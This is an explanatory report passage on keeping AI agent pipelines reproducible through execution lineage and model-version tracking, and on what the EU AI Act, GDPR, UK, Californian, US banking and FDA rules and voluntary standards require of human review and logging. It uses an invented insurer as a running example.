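In *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, Rosen and Rosen (2026) propose execution lineage to prevent this. An engineer divides the work into steps and declares which earlier results each step may use. The software identifies each step by a hash of its specification, its inputs and the hashes of the steps it depends on. If the hash is unchanged, the software restores the stored result. Otherwise, it runs the step again, and the hashes of all later steps that depend on it change too. A corrected invoice would change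 the repair estimate and the recommendation, but not the section on the policy.

In tests on updating a policy memo, execution lineage left the final memo unchanged in every run when the new information concerned an unrelated part of the work. Agents working in a loop rewrote the memo and often brought in the unrelated material. When someone edited an intermediate document, all the systems produced a final memo that reflected the edit, but only execution lineage kept all the other documents consistent with it.

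Both researchers work for a company, ThruWire, and the test was small, with only two controlled tasks. The software scored perfectly on unchanged work because it was designed to return a stored copy. The more interesting finding is that the other systems could produce a good final memo while leaving contradictions in the supporting documents, which would cause problems at the next update.

Rosen and Rosen call a step deterministic if the system can either restore its earlier result or show that something about the step has changed. This is weaker than the usual meaning, because if a step has to run again, the model may still give a different answer from the same inputs.

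### When the provider changes the model

How reliably a step can be identified depends on the information used to identify it. If the insurer rents its model, it knows the model name it requested but not everything that ran under that name. Figalová and colleagues could report only the model names displayed on screen, because the providers did not disclose the full versions. They warn that nobody can be sure of reproducing their screenings, even with the published instructions and files.

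The simplest case is a model's retirement. Providers' documentation lists the dates when older models will stop working. After that date, the insurer can still replay the March run from its log, but it can't rerun it. If the insurer uses a general model name that always points to the newest version, it can lose access to the March version even sooner, without noticing. Requesting a dated version avoids this for as long as the provider offers it.

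Changes in how a provider runs a model are harder to notice. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three infrastructure bugs that had made some of Claude's answers worse in the preceding weeks. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for longer inputs, although customers had asked for the same model throughout. Services that forward requests to providers can also change which host runs a model. The harness study used such a service, so it had to fix the host for each model. An outage at one provider had produced malformed responses unrelated to the agents.

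Pan and colleagues treat evidence of reliability as expired once the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change. An organisation can only apply this sensible rule to changes it knows about. The insurer can look for others by running the same 200 test claims every night. If its agent normally succeeds on 90% of them, random variation will usually move the result by no more than about four points. A fall to 80% would be clear the next morning, but it would take about a week of results to distinguish a fall to 88% from random variation.

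When a provider announces a retirement, the insurer should run the old and new versions side by side while it still can, and run the old version twice. Without the second run, the insurer can't tell how much of the difference between versions comes from the upgrade. In one case, 8.3% of GPT-5.4's screening decisions changed between two runs, so if a new version changes 9% of decisions, most of that may be run-to-run variation. The insurer can't make this comparison after the retirement date.

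## What laws and standards require of human review and records

So far the invented insurer has decided for itself what to log and how carefully its reviewers should work. In many places, laws also govern these choices. The requirements depend on where the policyholder lives, what the model is for and sometimes how closely the reviewer looked at the claim.

### The AI Act's duties, and when they start

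The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which are listed in two annexes. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Annex III covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Household claims are on neither list, so the insurer's claims model is probably not high-risk, but the insurer should still write down why. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that using AI to route insurance claims needs proper analysis, and that few companies have an approved record of their reasoning (IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*).

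If the insurer also sells health insurance and builds a model to set premiums, that model is high-risk. The insurer is the model's provider, because it developed the model and put it into service under its own name. It is also the deployer, because it uses the model.

As of December 2026, there is still a year to prepare for the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). According to the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that moved the dates, technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance a heavier burden than expected (European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026)).

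Article 14 mainly addresses the provider. In the European Commission's consolidated text, it requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe stop. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest demand, since a provider could argue that an on-screen warning satisfies the wording. Even physicians who had completed a course on evaluating AI output did worse when its recommendations were wrong.

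Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Overseers need competence, training, authority and "the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, tell people that it plays a part in decisions about them, and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed. A separate duty, covering AI systems generally, used to require organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI. The Omnibus weakened this duty, and organisations must now take measures to support that understanding.

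### Logs and incident reports

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use (European Commission's *Article 12*). The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act doesn't specify what data to log. Only remote biometric identification has a minimum list, which includes the identity of the people who verified a match. Article 12 doesn't expressly require the premium model's records to include what the reviewer saw or how long she took.

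Under Article 26, deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise. If no other rule required longer storage, an insurer could delete the record of a March decision in October. If a customer then complained in November, the insurer could no longer explain what happened, even though it had complied with the article.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which the Act defines as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused, or probably caused, the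 incident. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73* gives the final deadlines as 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if somebody died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies an incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities.

If the 75 wrong refusals had come from a high-risk system, the insurer might well have had to report them as a breach of equality law if they fell mainly on one ethnic group, but probably not if they were spread at random. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, but providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a similar duty under Article 55, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. For comparison, OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services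 Australia about an incident that its security team had already documented.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* describes the delay as covering Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its start date seems not to have changed. But the rules that define a high-risk system are delayed, so Article 73 probably has little to apply to before December 2027.

### When a score is already the decision

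Data protection law already applies to household claims. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. The conditions are tighter for health data and other sensitive data, so the insurer avoided some legal trouble by keeping injury claims out of the automated path.

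An organisation cannot always avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate a score and another make the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a woman who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank decided. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

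The Court was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could reply that it had not made the decision.

The invented insurer would face the same question if it bought fraud scores from another company. If its reviewers refused nearly every claim with a score above 80, the seller's score could legally count as the decision, no matter who signed the letter. That would be much harder to argue if reviewers investigated each of these claims and paid a third of them. The Court did not say what rate of agreement would be too high, and reviewers could also agree with the scores often because the scores are good, so the insurer would need evidence of what its reviewers did.

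### What counts as human involvement

Article 22 doesn't apply if a person really takes part in the decision. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, that involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The UK relaxed its rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a change from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data still face tighter restrictions. An organisation that makes a significant automated decision must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human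 intervention and contest the result.

Under the new UK wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this has to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision can easily look for human involvement at the wrong point (*What is ADM?*, 2026). At the insurer, a clerk who corrects a date before the model scores a claim has taken part in the workflow but not in the decision. The manager who set the €5,000 limit months earlier has not taken part in the decision either.

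According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, the practical test for employers is whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. The details may change, because the ICO's March 2026 text was a consultation draft. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, the final version was expected later that year, followed by a statutory code.

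California's privacy regulations contain the most specific test of human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Without such a person, a business that uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision has to give notice, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. Significant decisions are those on lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. An earlier draft also included insurance, but the final text dropped it. The regulations have been in force since 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these requirements.

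The European and Californian data protection tests and the AI Act all call for reviewers to have competence and authority. The two data protection tests also call for them to look at more than the model's output. None of the three sets a minimum review time. The EDPS says reviewers should have enough time, and the AI Act's "necessary support" could reasonably include it, but in the data protection tests the need for time follows mainly from the duty to consider the information.

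### Ten seconds a case

Suppose one of the insurer's reviewers spends ten seconds on each claim the model has marked as probably not payable, then signs the refusal. At that speed, she could clear the day's 1,000 escalated claims in under three hours. The insurer had planned for 17 people to do this work.

She may easily meet the requirement for competence, because she has handled claims for 15 years. She also has formal authority, since her screen has a button for paying the claim. A regulator would want to know whether she can use that authority in practice. If her manager questions every override, or the system counts overrides against her target, her authority is doubtful.

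She fails the information requirement because nobody can consider the file's 12 pages and several photographs in ten seconds, even though all of them are one click away. Her refusals would probably fail the European and UK tests, and they would fail California's if it covered insurance.

Ten seconds can be enough to review a claim that the insurer has already paid, because the reviewer only has to compare two reference numbers and two dates, but it would be a token gesture on a disputed roof leak. A fixed minimum, such as two minutes a case, would be easy to check, but it would also encourage reviewers to leave files open while they did something else.

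An insurer that fails the test has made a solely automated decision, though the refusal may still be correct and lawful. In the EU, the insurer would need one of the three exceptions and the safeguards that go with it. It would probably argue that automated refusals are necessary for the contract, but that is hard to maintain if its staff used to refuse claims without difficulty. In the UK, it could rely on the new rules if the claim involved no sensitive data, but it would have to offer the safeguards. An insurer that believes a person makes its decisions probably hasn't prepared to meet either set of requirements.

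### Banks and medical devices

US bank regulators have long expected banks to check their models. The regulators' main guidance, SR 11-7, dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it on 17 April with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It states that failing to follow it won't lead to supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices.

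It describes three parts of validating a bank's model: examining whether the design makes sense, comparing the outputs with what later happened, and monitoring the model as customers and markets change. Critics of the model should have the expertise to judge it, the independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. A reviewer of individual claims needs much the same things.

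The guidance excludes generative AI and agents, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving. It therefore covers a bank's conventional credit model but not an agent that investigates loan applications, even though the agent is much harder to reproduce. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that these tools are still subject to the general expectations for risk management in banks. The agencies plan to ask for public comment on them, and in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

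Medical devices have a different problem. A manufacturer that retrains its software may need a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each significant change. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve certain changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. For software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, it might work like this:

1. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, such as retraining once a year on scans from new hospitals.
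2. It sets out a protocol, which covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results a new version must achieve.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls those risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can release updates that follow the plan without a new submission.

A manufacturer can't use the plan to release a new version that misses the required results, or to make a change that the plan doesn't describe, such as using the software on a different kind of scan. The plan is optional, but a manufacturer that uses one has to follow it.

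### Voluntary standards

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, describes how an organisation should assign responsibility, assess the effects of its AI systems, keep records and correct problems. An outside auditor can certify the organisation. The certificate covers only these management processes, so it doesn't show that a particular model is accurate or that the organisation meets the AI Act's requirements.

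The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework has no certificate. It groups the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations that follow it should, among other things, define and assess their processes for human oversight, show that a system is valid and reliable, and have a way of switching it off. Both documents are voluntary, though a customer can make either binding by writing it into a contract. For the insurer, they are mainly useful as a list of questions that a law on automated decisions does not cover, such as who owns the model after its developer leaves.

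### Consistent performance and identical outputs

None of these rules requires a system to give identical outputs when someone runs it twice. The closest is Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). The provider must declare the accuracy level and how it was measured. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and those that keep learning in use must limit the risk that their own biased outputs distort what they learn next.

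Because the requirement is to perform consistently "in those respects", a model whose accuracy stays at 94% is consistent in that respect, even if server load changes its answers in a few dozen cases. A regulator could perhaps treat frequent changes of verdict as inconsistencies under the resilience rule, but that rule requires as much resilience as possible and does not prohibit all inconsistencies.

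| Rule | Binding in December 2026? | What has to stay consistent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not until December 2027 or August 2028 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| GDPR Article 22 and UK Articles 22A–22D | Yes | No rule on repeated outputs |
| California's regulations | In force, with existing users due to comply by 1 January 2027 | No rule on repeated outputs |
| US bank guidance | No | Performance, judged against the bank's own thresholds |
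| FDA change control plan | Only for manufacturers that have one | Performance, within the plan's limits |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework | No | Management processes, and valid and reliable performance |

A retrained mammography model could therefore satisfy its plan and still give many women a different result from the previous version. A manufacturer can add a limit on such changes, known as churn, to its protocol.

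The GDPR does require explanations, though. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. The insurer would rely on its stored record to explain a refusal from March, and a rerun would add little.

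### Better decisions or more paperwork

Supporters of these duties can point to the insurer, which could identify its 75 wrong refusals within hours because it had logged the version and the reviewer for every claim. Oversight records can also improve a system if somebody uses them. The law firm DLA Piper recommends analysing overrides and feeding patterns of disagreement back into monitoring, training and changes to the model.

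Sceptics, most fully Green, argue that a duty to have a reviewer can legitimise a flawed system without making it safer. There are signs of this in practice. IAPP says that companies asked to document human oversight often produce an organisational chart and assume that is enough. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The EU's reasons for the Omnibus only partly support the sceptics, because the EU attributes much of the burden to delays in issuing standards and setting up authorities rather than to the duties themselves.

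Enforcement could settle some of this, but the AI Act's duties on oversight and logging have been postponed and cannot yet be enforced, so the evidence comes from data protection law. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court held that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining automated rejections of credit card applications to the customers who asked.

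These cases show that a court can recognise when a reviewer is only nominal and that silence about an automated refusal can be expensive, but not that anyone's decisions became more accurate. Article 15 obliges a provider to declare how accurate its system is, but none of the provisions above clearly obliges a deployer to measure the accuracy of decisions after review. A company could therefore have trained, well-informed and fully authorised reviewers, and a complete log of their work, without ever discovering that they add more errors than they remove.
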